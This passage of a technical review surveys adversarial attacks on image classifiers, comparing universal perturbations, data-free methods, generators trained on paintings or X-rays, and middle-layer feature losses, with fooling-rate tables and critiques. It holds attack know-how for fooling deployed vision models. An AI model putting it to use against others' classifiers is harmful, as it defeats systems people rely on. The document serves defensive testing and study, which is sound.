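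The untargeted loss also complicates comparisons between datasets. The pattern for GoogLeNet reached 88.9% when fitted on ImageNet with this loss, about 12 points more than the targeted pattern fitted on COCO. The targeted pattern fitted on ImageNet reached only 77.7%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the aim and loss rather than from having the victim's data.

### Pictures synthesised from the network itself

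An attacker who has the victim's weights but no photographs can use the weights to make images for fitting the perturbation. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, call these images class impressions. They start from random noise, choose a class such as "squirrel monkey", and repeatedly change the pixels to raise that class's logit. They use the logit because the softmax probability can also rise when the other logits fall, which gives poorer images. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes during this process make the images less fragile. The process stops when the network's confidence reaches a value drawn at random between 55% and 99%, so the set contains both easy and hard examples.

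Ten impressions for each of the 1,000 classes gave 10,000 images for fitting the perturbation, the same number that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used. The impressions contain recognisable fragments of objects, repeated at odd angles, but clearly do not look like photographs.

Mopuri and colleagues then trained a small network to turn ten random numbers into a universal perturbation. One part of the loss lowers the victim's confidence in its original label:

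−log(1 − p(x + v))

Here p is the probability the victim gives to the label it assigned to the clean impression x. The other part rewards differences between the patterns, so that the network doesn't produce the same one every time.

With a budget of 10, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 75.3%, close to the 78.9% from real photographs. On ResNet-152 it was only 60.7%, compared with 84.0% from real photographs. Random noise between −10 and 10, a more lenient control than the Gaussian noise of Naseer and colleagues, changed 8% to 13% of labels.

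Results on other networks were mixed. A pattern fitted on GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on 59.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for the original algorithm with real photographs. But a pattern fitted on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 45.3%, compared with 63.4% for the original algorithm. Fitting one pattern on three networks at once helped more consistently. That pattern fooled three other networks on an average of 68.5% of images, whereas patterns fitted on just one of the first three averaged between 52% and 61%.

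### No images at all

Mopuri and Garg went further and optimised the pattern without any fitting images. They feed the pattern alone into the network and try to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible, on the theory that these false responses will drown out the real ones once the pattern is added to a photograph. The loss is:

−log(a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K)

Here a₁ to a_K are the average activations of the K layers. The product keeps the optimisation from concentrating on the layers that are easiest to excite. If two layers have average activations of 0.1 and 10, raising the first by 0.1 doubles the product, while raising the second by 0.1 increases it by 1%. Either change would increase a sum by 0.1.

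The attack, Fast Feature Fool, takes about two minutes on GoogLeNet, whereas the original algorithm takes nearly four hours. Its fooling rate was 56.4% on GoogLeNet, well above the original algorithm's rate with 500 images, but only 47.1% on VGG-16.

Mopuri and Garg's method is not entirely data-independent, because they used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the pattern to keep. The images did not directly shape the pattern, but an attacker with no images would have to choose a version in some other way.

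Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, improved on this approach by using the unfinished pattern as a source of fitting images. They noticed that different parts of a universal perturbation look like different things to a network. DenseNet-121 labelled one whole pattern "safe", but labelled crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Each step of their method has four parts:

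- Add random noise to the current pattern, cut out ten random regions and enlarge them to full size. These are the fitting images for this step.
- Rotate or rescale each one slightly, or shuffle its blocks.
- Give more weight to the images whose output probabilities change least when the pattern is added.
- Update the pattern to increase the activations of the convolutional layers.

Rotating, rescaling and shuffling plain noise made the attack worse, but doing the same with crops from the pattern made it better. This supports the idea that the crops supply some of the structure that noise lacks. The method again uses some data, since Lee and colleagues chose several settings using 1,000 ImageNet training images.

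The next table compares untargeted results at a budget of 10. In every row, the attacker has the weights of the network under attack.

| Fitting images | Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | Mopuri and colleagues | 8.6% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 from ImageNet | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 78.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
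| ImageNet, untargeted loss | Zhang and colleagues | 94.3% | 95.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| COCO, targeted loss | Zhang and colleagues | 92.2% | 91.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Places365, targeted loss | Zhang and colleagues | 92.1% | 91.5% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Jigsaw patterns | 2021 survey | 89.5% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 65.4% |
| Class impressions | Mopuri and colleagues | 71.6% | 72.8% | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| None (Fast Feature Fool) | Mopuri and Garg; ResNet-152 from Mopuri and colleagues | 47.1% | 43.6% | 56.4% | 29.8% |
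| Crops of the pattern itself | Lee and colleagues | 96.3% | 94.7% | 81.4% | 85.7% |

A 2025 method that uses no photographs beats the original algorithm, which uses 10,000, on all four networks. Small differences between rows mean little, because the same method can give very different results in different papers. For GD-UAP, an extension of Fast Feature Fool, the survey lists 63.1% on VGG-16 and 71.4% on GoogLeNet, while Lee and colleagues list 90.0% and 45.9%.

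Lee and colleagues also compared their data-free method with SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that uses ImageNet images. SGA-UAP did better by 2 to 11 points on the surrogate, the network that the attacker holds, but the data-free method usually did better on other networks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the data-free patterns fooled the four other networks on an average of 77.7% of images, compared with 69.1% for SGA-UAP. The data-free method also transferred better from three of the four other surrogates. Using real images may tie the pattern more closely to the surrogate, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data because the methods also differ in their losses and in their use of rotation and rescaling.

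The perturbation budget can matter more than the number or kind of images. When Lee and colleagues fitted a pattern on ResNet-50 and tested it on Inception-v3, another convolutional network, the fooling rate was 29.0% at a budget of 8, 42.3% at 10 and 74.2% at 16.

The attack's success also depends on the type of network. A pattern fitted on DeiT3, a vision transformer, changed only 9.5% of that network's labels, about as many as random noise changes in the convolutional networks above. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the method's design, which targets convolutional layers, so the result is only weak evidence that transformers in general resist universal perturbations.

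### From ImageNet-trained to Places-trained networks

A pattern made without ImageNet photographs might work better on networks trained on other data. Mopuri and Garg tested this by making patterns on ImageNet-trained networks and applying them to Places-trained networks of the same or nearly the same design. They attacked 20,500 photographs from Places-205. The test therefore changed both the victim's training data and the attacked images, but kept the architecture almost constant.

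Mopuri and Garg report the absolute change in fooling rate but not whether the rate rose or fell. They discuss the changes mostly as losses, and the next table presents them that way, with starting rates from the ImageNet results above.

| Network | Pattern | ImageNet-trained victim | Absolute change | Places-trained victim, if the rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | Original algorithm | 93.3% | 30.05 points | 63.3% |
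| CaffeNet | Fast Feature Fool | 80.9% | 18.59 points | 62.3% |
| VGG-16 | Original algorithm | 78.3% | 18.89 points | 59.4% |
| VGG-16 | Fast Feature Fool | 47.1% | 3.96 points | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | Original algorithm | 78.9% | 24.50 points | 54.4% |
| GoogLeNet | Fast Feature Fool | 56.4% | 6.10 points | 50.3% |

Mopuri and Garg conclude that data-independent perturbations transfer far better and can pose a more serious threat. The first claim is defensible if "better" means keeping more of the original effect. If all the changes are drops, Fast Feature Fool would keep 92% of its fooling rate on VGG-16, and the original, data-based algorithm would keep 76%. But the data-based pattern would still fool the Places-trained victim more often on all three networks, by 16 points on VGG-16 and 1 point on CaffeNet. An attacker would care about the final rate and so would choose the data-based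 pattern.

Whether the fooling rate rose or fell matters for GoogLeNet. If Fast Feature Fool's rate rose by 6.10 points, it would be 62.5%, higher than the original algorithm's. A rise is possible, because the Places-trained networks seem easier to fool. When Mopuri and Garg used Fast Feature Fool to make a pattern directly on the Places-trained GoogLeNet, the fooling rate was 78.1%, about 22 points higher than on the ImageNet-trained version. On VGG-16, Fast Feature Fool would still be below the original algorithm after a rise, at 51.1%. A tester who repeats this experiment should report both fooling rates.

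### Targeted success is much harder to transfer

The proxy results above show that an attacker with the victim's weights can push most images towards a chosen label without any of the victim's data. This largely stops working when the attacker has to use a different network. Zhang and colleagues fitted "sea lion" patterns on COCO photographs and tested them on ImageNet images with five networks. These are some of the results:

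| Surrogate | Victim | Untargeted rate | Labelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | 41.3% | 0.02% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.7% | 0.01% |

Apart from the two VGG networks, no pair of different networks had a targeted success rate above 1.63%. For comparison, 0.1% of the images in the ImageNet validation set are sea lions. The proxy images probably did not cause these low rates, since patterns fitted on the same photographs transferred fairly well between the two VGG networks.

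Zhang and colleagues describe their untargeted rates as the share of misclassified images, while the other papers count images whose predicted label changes. Errors that the victim model makes without any attack may therefore account for much of the lowest rates in the table.

### Unrelated images for an attacker who can query the victim

Images can also help an attacker who can query the victim network but lacks its weights. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* studies this case with perturbations fitted separately to each attacked image. The attacker first computes the gradients of a public network, DenseNet-121, on a set of auxiliary images. An explanation method marks the parts of each gradient that matter most to the network's decision. The attacker then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on these gradients.

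HopSkipJump, a query-based attack, normally tries random directions among all the colour values and uses the victim's labels to locate the nearest decision boundary. With the autoencoder, it tries only directions that resemble the public network's gradients. This works for much the same reason as universal perturbations do, because the useful directions occupy a small part of the space and different networks partly share them.

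In one test, the victim was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs of 200 bird species, and the auxiliary images came from ImageNet. The measure is the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Auxiliary images | Median perturbation size |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.79 |
| 6,000 | 0.72 |
| 9,000 | 0.58 |

These sizes are total lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and can't be compared with fooling rates. A size of 0.72 means an average change of about half a unit per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255. The first 1,000 images brought most of the improvement. The small rise at 3,000 is probably noise, since the study attacked only 100 images per victim.

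ImageNet contains some birds, so the study also varied the share of bird classes in the auxiliary set. The attack improved as that share rose from 0% to 30%, but even with no birds it beat the version without auxiliary images. The study also compared whole collections. The median perturbation size was 0.58 with ImageNet, 0.64 with Caltech-101 (another general object collection), 0.75 with faces and 0.79 with cars, so variety seems to help when the auxiliary images don't match the target subject.

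The auxiliary images helped less against a classifier of car models, also trained from scratch, than against the bird classifier. They reduced the median size only from 3.84 to about 3.4. The study suggests that perturbations for the bird classifier lie in fewer directions, which makes them easier to find.

### When more or closer images still help

For an attacker with the victim's weights, the value of extra images depends on the algorithm. The original algorithm keeps improving from 500 to 10,000 images, but by 10,000 a lack of images is probably no longer its main problem. On VGG-16, it fooled the network on only 78.5% of the images it was fitted on, so even perfect generalisation would not have raised its rate on new images much further. Zhang and colleagues reached 94.3% on new images from the same collection. Their better optimisation probably explains most of the difference, although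 their 1,000 steps could have used up to 32,000 images.

Closer images help most when the alternative lacks the variety of real photographs. According to the 2021 survey, replacing ImageNet with jigsaw patterns under the same cosine loss lowered the attack's success rate by about 3 points on GoogLeNet (from 90.5% to 87.6%) but by 25 points on ResNet-152 (from 90.2% to 65.4%). Replacing it with COCO or Places365 lowered the rate by about 1 point on GoogLeNet. The bird experiment shows that closer images also help an attacker who relies on queries, although the first 1,000 general photographs help more than adding more images or more birds.

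An owner who keeps the training images private but builds on downloadable weights should therefore expect little protection from the secrecy. A tester can check this by fitting a pattern on a varied public collection of photographs, using a method that averages gradients over batches. If the original algorithm fails with photographs from a different dataset, the network may still be vulnerable, because that algorithm did badly with Places images on a network that other methods fooled easily. All the proxy collections here consist of photographs, so these results don't show whether images in a different style, such as paintings, would work as well.

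## Training a perturbation generator on paintings to fool photograph classifiers

Replacing the victim's images with paintings is a harder test of transfer than replacing them with photographs from another collection. For *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images, 10,000 chest X-rays or the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, and used each generator to attack ImageNet photographs.

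A generator is a compromise between universal perturbations and per-image attacks. It needs one long training run, but then perturbs each new image differently without further optimisation. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits the idea to *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP; Poursaeed and colleagues, 2018), although Baluja and Fischer had trained a network to perturb images a year earlier. GAP could produce one universal pattern or a separate perturbation for each image. Naseer and colleagues object that such generators needed images from the victim's distribution, or a stand-in such as the class impressions of Mopuri and colleagues.

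### The training loop

The method uses two networks, a generator and a surrogate. The generator takes an image and returns another of the same size. Its design comes from style transfer, where a network redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The surrogate is a pretrained classifier with frozen weights that only scores classes. The paper calls it a "discriminator", but in generative adversarial networks that term means a network trained alongside the generator to classify images as real or generated.

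Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of fitting images x and record the label y that the surrogate gives to each.
2. Run the images through the generator to get G(x), which may differ from x by any amount.
3. Force every colour value back to within ε of its original, which gives the adversarial image x′.
4. Run x and x′ through the surrogate and compute the loss from both sets of logits.
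5. Adjust the generator's weights to raise the loss.

The formula for the third part is:

x′ = clip( min( x + ε, max( G(x), x − ε ) ) )

The outer "clip" keeps values in the valid range for an image. If the budget is 10 and the original value is 120, an output of 200 becomes 130 and an output of 114 stays the same.

The label y is the surrogate's own prediction, so the attacker can use unlabelled paintings, including paintings of things outside the surrogate's classes. Naseer and colleagues trained for ten passes through the paintings. Longer training improved transfer to ordinary victims but reduced transfer to victims trained to resist attacks.

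### The relativistic loss, worked on three logits

An obvious loss for part 4 is cross-entropy, which is high when the surrogate gives the label y a low probability. Write a for the logits of the clean image and a′ for those of the perturbed one:

CE = −log( exp(a′ᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ) )

This loss ignores the clean image. Naseer and colleagues replaced each logit with its change, an idea they took from a 2018 paper on generative adversarial networks:

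RCE = −log( exp(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the perturbation changes the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0). Ordinary cross-entropy uses the new logits, which give the first class a probability of 0.26, so the loss is 1.35. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the logits, (−3, 2, 0), which give the first class a probability of 0.006, so the loss is 5.13.

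The generator learns only from gradients, so the larger loss value doesn't by itself make the attack stronger. For either loss, the gradient for each logit is that class's share, minus 1 for the correct class:

| | Cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before any change, logits (5, 1, 0) | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Gradient before any change | (−0.024, 0.018, 0.007) | (−0.667, 0.333, 0.333) |
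| Loss at logits (2, 3, 0) | 1.35 | 5.13 |
| Gradient at logits (2, 3, 0) | (−0.741, 0.705, 0.035) | (−0.994, 0.876, 0.118) |

At the start, the relativistic gradient for the correct class is 27 times larger than the cross-entropy gradient, because cross-entropy has almost no slope when the surrogate is confident. Once the label has changed, the relativistic gradient is only about a third larger.

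Naseer and colleagues sketch a proof that the relativistic gradient is always stronger than the cross-entropy gradient. For the correct class, this is true if y is the surrogate's own label for the clean image, because subtracting the clean logits then lowers class y at least as much as any other class. They say it also holds for images that the surrogate misclassifies, but it can fail for these images if y is the true label. For example, if the first class is correct and the logits are (0, 5, 0) both before and after the perturbation, the gradient for that class is −0.99 under cross-entropy and −0.67 under the relativistic loss.

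Stronger gradients may not be the main benefit of the relativistic loss, because the paper's optimiser, Adam, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a uniform increase. The loss seems to help more by balancing how much each image contributes to the update. Under cross-entropy, images that already fool the surrogate dominate the update, and images it still labels with confidence contribute almost nothing. The relativistic loss gives both kinds similar weight.

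The relativistic loss improved the attack in the paper's own comparison. With paintings as training images, ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10, it raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.21% to 86.95%. It added 7 to 9 percentage points on VGG-19, SqueezeNet and DenseNet-121, which are all convolutional networks. The attack doesn't depend on this loss, since perturbations from generators trained with ordinary cross-entropy already transferred well from paintings to photographs.

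### Results with a surrogate trained on photographs

The next table gives fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at a budget of 10, for surrogates and victims all trained on ImageNet. For comparison, Naseer and colleagues include a last column with the rates for the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which was also fitted on ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Victim | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet | Universal pattern |
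|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 85.9% | 88.8% | 93.3% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 41.0% | 42.6% | 53.0% | 58.0% |

Between the two VGG networks, training on paintings works practically as well as training on ImageNet. For other pairs of networks, it does 5 to 12 points worse. The pair of networks matters much more than the training images. On ResNet-152, the older universal pattern beats every generator trained on a VGG network.

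In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) repeated the experiment with five ImageNet-trained surrogates, attacking 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again at a budget of 10. Averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks, the relativistic method fooled the victim on 76.5% of photographs after training on ImageNet, 76.8% after training on paintings and 80.5% after training on comics.

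These averages hide large differences between surrogates. With ResNet-152 as the victim and paintings as the fitting images, the fooling rate was:

| Surrogate | Fooling rate on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 46.0% |
| VGG-16 | 57.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 96.4% |

With Inception-v3, the generator trained on paintings did better than the one trained on ImageNet, which reached only 82.7%. An attacker with paintings and a well-chosen surrogate is therefore better off than one with the victim's training photographs and a poorly chosen surrogate.

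The replication also shows roughly how much results vary between laboratories. For transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, Nakka and Salzmann got 57.6% with paintings and 54.0% with comics, while Naseer and colleagues got 47.9% and 58.2%. A gap of a few points between two image collections in a single experiment is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The amount of training also differs, since Nakka and Salzmann made one pass through ImageNet (roughly 80,000 updates) and ten through the paintings (roughly 50,000).

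The attacker probably doesn't need 80,000 paintings. Nakka and Salzmann varied the number of ImageNet images, with SqueezeNet as the surrogate, and the fooling rates levelled off at about 5,000 images. They did not report this result for paintings.

X-rays work much less well than paintings for training the generator, even when the surrogate was trained on photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, a generator trained on X-rays fooled VGG-16 on 85.6% of photographs but ResNet-152 on only 23.3%, less than half the rate of a generator trained on paintings. Nakka and Salzmann found that DenseNet-121's features for paintings and comics are close to its features for ImageNet photographs, while those for X-rays are further away. The paintings and comics also show many of the same subjects as ImageNet, especially people, so the results for them involve a change of style more than of content.

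### Results with a chest X-ray surrogate

In all the experiments above, the surrogate had learned from the victim's training photographs. Naseer and colleagues removed this advantage by using CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, as the surrogate. Its classes have nothing to do with the attacked images. They probably used the version that scores 14 medical findings, since their loss compares classes. In that case, the "correct label" of a landscape painting would be a finding such as an enlarged heart.

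| Budget | Victim | Gaussian noise | X-rays | Paintings | Comics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | VGG-19 | 23.59% | 40.81% | 47.12% | 48.47% |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 18.06% | 22.00% | 31.52% | 33.69% |
| 10 | DenseNet-121 | 17.05% | 20.53% | 29.00% | 31.81% |
| 16 | VGG-19 | 33.80% | 62.14% | 66.52% | 67.75% |
| 16 | ResNet-50 | 25.76% | 34.49% | 47.51% | 51.78% |
| 16 | DenseNet-121 | 23.30% | 31.81% | 44.50% | 50.37% |
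| 32 | VGG-19 | 61.07% | 88.12% | 87.08% | 87.90% |
| 32 | ResNet-50 | 47.21% | 62.17% | 69.05% | 71.91% |
| 32 | DenseNet-121 | 39.90% | 59.49% | 63.78% | 71.85% |

At a budget of 10, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 was 13 percentage points higher with a generator trained on paintings than with noise, and 4 points higher with one trained on X-rays. The 4-point difference is far outside sampling error with 50,000 photographs, but it is small, and a control that matched the average size of the perturbation could shrink it further. The paper describes transfer from X-rays as "much better than the Gaussian noise", which fits the result for VGG-19 but not for the other two networks attacked at this budget.

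X-rays did worse than paintings in eight of the nine rows, although the surrogate was trained on X-rays. An attacker apparently gains more by training the generator on images that resemble the attacked photographs than on images that resemble the surrogate's training data. Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little texture, which photograph classifiers rely on. The X-ray set was also the smallest, but its 10,000 images exceeded the number at which Nakka and Salzmann's curves flattened.

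However, the surrogate may also have been trained on photographs. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) started from a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights and trained all of its layers on X-rays. If Naseer and colleagues used weights made this way, their surrogate started from weights trained on the victims' training photographs, and the experiment doesn't show what a surrogate trained only on X-rays would achieve.

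The results suggest that this inheritance did not help the attack much. One of the three victims is also a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, so it has the surrogate's architecture and perhaps even the same starting weights, yet it was the hardest to fool. A proper test would be to train the X-ray network from random weights and repeat the attack. This would require training new generators, because the paper's GitHub page, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, lists generators only for the four ImageNet-trained surrogates.

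### The 99% and 88% figures

The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to about 99% at a budget of 10 for generators trained on "Paintings, Cartoons or Medical images". Its conclusion gives about 88% for generators trained on X-rays and about 72% for those trained on comics. The attackers have different resources in the two cases, so the figures are not estimates of the same thing.

The 99% figure comes from attacks between similar ImageNet-trained networks, so it shows only that an attacker with such a surrogate doesn't also need the victim's photographs. It doesn't apply to attacks that use medical images with a medical surrogate.

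The 88% figure is for an attacker who has X-rays and the X-ray network and may change every colour value by up to 32. At that budget, noise alone changes most of VGG-19's labels. At a budget of 10, the same attack reaches only 40.8%. The paper's conclusion lists VGG-16 as the attacked network, but the matching result in its table is for VGG-19. The 72% for comics also depends on the budget of 32 and falls to 32–34% at a budget of 10.

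An owner whose classifier resembles a public ImageNet network should plan for fooling rates around 99%. If the attacker has no suitable public network, the results with the X-ray surrogate are a closer guide.

### Does the loss learn a signal independent of the distribution?

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transfer to the relativistic loss. In their account, comparing clean and perturbed images gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on which images it is trained on. If so, the loss should help more when the generator is trained on paintings than when it is trained on ImageNet images. Their ablation doesn't test this because it used only paintings.

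Nakka and Salzmann ran GAP, whose loss makes no comparison with the clean image, next to the relativistic method on all three collections. These are the average fooling rates over the same 20 pairs of networks:

| Fitting images | GAP | Relativistic method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 76.5% | 3.0 points |
| Comics | 76.9% | 80.5% | 3.6 points |
| Paintings | 72.9% | 76.8% | 3.9 points |

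The gain is nearly the same for all three collections. GAP itself lost only 0.6 points when trained on paintings instead of ImageNet, so an attacker can train on paintings and fool photograph classifiers without the relativistic loss.

The small differences in gain mean little, because the gain varied widely between surrogates. On comics, the relativistic method did 23 points better than GAP with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but 8 points worse with DenseNet-121. On ImageNet, the gain was always between 1 and 4 points. With X-rays, where a signal independent of the distribution should help most, GAP and the relativistic method performed about equally when transferring from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 (23.2% and 23.3%).

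Naseer and colleagues also split ImageNet into two halves and found that the relativistic loss beat cross-entropy on classes the surrogate was not trained on. This is evidence that the loss is a general improvement, but not that it helps specifically across image styles.

Reviewers raised the problem before the paper was published at NeurIPS in 2019. In the reviews, which the conference put online, one reviewer wrote that the paper did not explain the fundamental reason for the loss's benefit. Another asked about a figure in which a generator trained on paintings made the classifier assign every example to the same class. In the published version, the five photographs are labeled as a bee eater, a cardoon, an impala, an anemone fish and a crane, and the classifier labels all five "jigsaw puzzle" after perturbation.

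The figure suggests a simpler explanation. The generator may have learned to add nearly the same texture to every image, a texture that the surrogate classifies as one class. The paintings would then serve mainly as varied backgrounds during training, as the proxy photographs did for the targeted universal perturbations of Zhang and colleagues. This would also explain why X-rays, which are all alike, work badly. A third reviewer doubted the paper's term "instance-agnostic" because the generator computes a separate perturbation for each image, but these perturbations may differ little if this explanation is right.

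Five examples are too few to establish this, but a tester can check it with little computation. The tester first counts how often each wrong label appears among the fooled images, then averages the generator's perturbations over many photographs and adds this fixed pattern, scaled to the same budget, to new photographs. If the pattern fools the victim classifier nearly as often as the generator does, the generator has in effect learned a universal perturbation.

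In a later paper, *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, the same first author and colleagues (Naseer, Khan et al., 2021) argue that earlier methods suit targeted attacks poorly because they rely on class boundaries, which differ between models. Their new loss matches the distribution of perturbed images to that of images from the target class. Nakka and Salzmann make a similar criticism of untargeted generators and attack features in the middle layers instead.

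### Later benchmarks

The 2019 paper reported that its generator also beat attacks that optimise each image separately. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, a generator trained on paintings succeeded on 98.9% of 1,000 photographs against a version of ResNet-152. The best per-image attack from the same surrogate succeeded on 59.2%.

Later per-image attacks reversed this ranking in at least one large test. Li and colleagues compared the generator method with a per-image attack that combined several ways of varying the image during optimisation. Both used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 8. These are the accuracies after the attack, down from 100%, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

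| Victim | Generator | Per-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 31.5% | 7.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 57.2% | 10.2% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.1% | 49.5% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 87.0% | 50.2% |
| Average of ten victims | 70.0% | 31.1% |

Wang and colleagues got much higher success rates for the generator method at a budget of 16, with 96% to 99% on four convolutional networks. On transformers, the rates were 38.3% on ViT, 44.6% on PiT, 68.7% on Swin and 91.6% on Visformer, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both benchmarks compare attack methods rather than training images, so they don't show how well a generator trained on paintings would fool transformers.

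The generator remains useful where speed matters, and later work has kept its basic design. *FACL-Attack* (2024), for example, follows the same training pipeline with a budget of 10 and uses the released generators as a baseline. A tester can use those generators for a quick first check of a convolutional network. If they don't fool it, the tester should still try a strong per-image attack, and also fit that attack on a transformer if the victim is one.

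## Disrupting middle-layer features to reach unknown tasks

In most of the painting experiments, the surrogate and the victim sorted images into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* has only ImageNet and public networks trained on it, and doesn't know what the victim classifies. Zhang and colleagues kept the generator design of Naseer and colleagues and a perturbation budget of 10. Their main change was to train the generator against a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its final layer.

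### Why the final layer is a poor target

A generator trained against the final layer learns to push images across the boundaries between ImageNet classes, for example from "sports car" to "convertible". A victim network that classifies 196 car models has different boundaries, so the same perturbation may not change its prediction. Middle layers respond to textures and object parts, which both the ImageNet network and the victim can use.

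Zhang and colleagues' results provide a fairly clean test of this argument. They trained two generators with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, one using the relativistic loss, which acts on the final layer, and the other using their own middle-layer loss. The table gives the victim models' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Victims | No attack | Final-layer loss | Middle-layer loss |
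|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ImageNet networks, including the surrogate | 74.2% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| Nine classifiers of birds, cars or aircraft | 90.9% | 61.9% | 29.2% |
| Four classifiers of small images | 85.4% | 65.1% | 66.7% |

The two losses worked equally well against ImageNet networks, but the final-layer loss was far weaker against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. This is consistent with overfitting to ImageNet's labels. The last row doesn't fit that explanation, because the middle-layer loss gained nothing there. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the middle-layer loss gained about 6 points on the same four tasks, so its advantage depends on both the surrogate and the victim's task.

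### The cosine loss

Write f(x) for the numbers that the chosen layer computes from the clean image and f(x′) for those it computes from the perturbed one. The generator learns to minimise their cosine similarity:

cos( f(x′), f(x) ) = f(x′) · f(x) / ( |f(x′)| × |f(x)| )

The dot in the numerator means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars mean the length of a vector. The loss is computed without labels. It equals 1 when the perturbed features are a scaled copy of the clean ones, and falls as the mix of active features changes.

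Nakka and Salzmann had already attacked middle layers, but they used the squared distance between the clean and perturbed images' features. Suppose a layer has three features and the clean image gives (4, 3, 0). One perturbation doubles every feature, giving (8, 6, 0), and another activates the third feature, giving (4, 3, 5). Both have a squared distance of 25 from the clean features. Their cosine similarities to the clean features are 1 and 0.71, so only the second perturbation, which changes what the layer detects, improves the cosine loss.

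For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues used the output of the third pooling layer, about halfway through the network. This output is a 28 by 28 grid with 256 channels, each holding one filter's responses across the grid.

### Random normalisation

Image collections differ in brightness and contrast. The pixel values of ImageNet photographs, for instance, vary about twice as much as those of SVHN, a collection of house numbers. A generator trained only on ImageNet may therefore fit the surrogate's response to one level of contrast. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues randomly rescale both the clean and the perturbed image before passing them to the surrogate:

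RN(x) = σ × (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, about 0.45 and 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1. The values μ′ and σ′ are random, with averages of 0.50 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.08 each.

With the average values, the formula multiplies contrast by roughly 0.3. For example, red values of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.39 and 0.58. The perturbation shrinks by the same factor, so the generator has to find patterns that still disturb the surrogate when the whole image has low contrast.

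Ordinary data augmentation did not strengthen the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft was 58.7% after the basic attack and 62.3% when training also used random crops, flips and colour changes. Using random normalisation instead lowered it to 47.8%.

### Domain-agnostic attention

Some channels of an ImageNet network respond to the object in an unfamiliar picture, while others respond mainly to the background. Zhang and colleagues average over all C channels to find the positions where the layer as a whole responds most:

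A = | f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_C(x) | / C

They call the resulting map "domain-agnostic attention". It has one value per position, and the new loss multiplies both sets of features by it:

cos( A ⊙ f(x′), A ⊙ f(x) )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. A appears on both sides, so the numerator contains its square, and a position with an average response of 2 gets 16 times the weight of one with an average of 0.5. The map has no settings to tune. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, the map from an ImageNet network resembles the one from a car classifier.

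Combining the two additions doesn't always help. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, using both helped except on the four tasks with small images, where random normalisation alone was better. With DenseNet-169, the combination did worse, apparently because rescaling weakened the network's response to the object, and the attention map relies on that response.

### Which layer to attack

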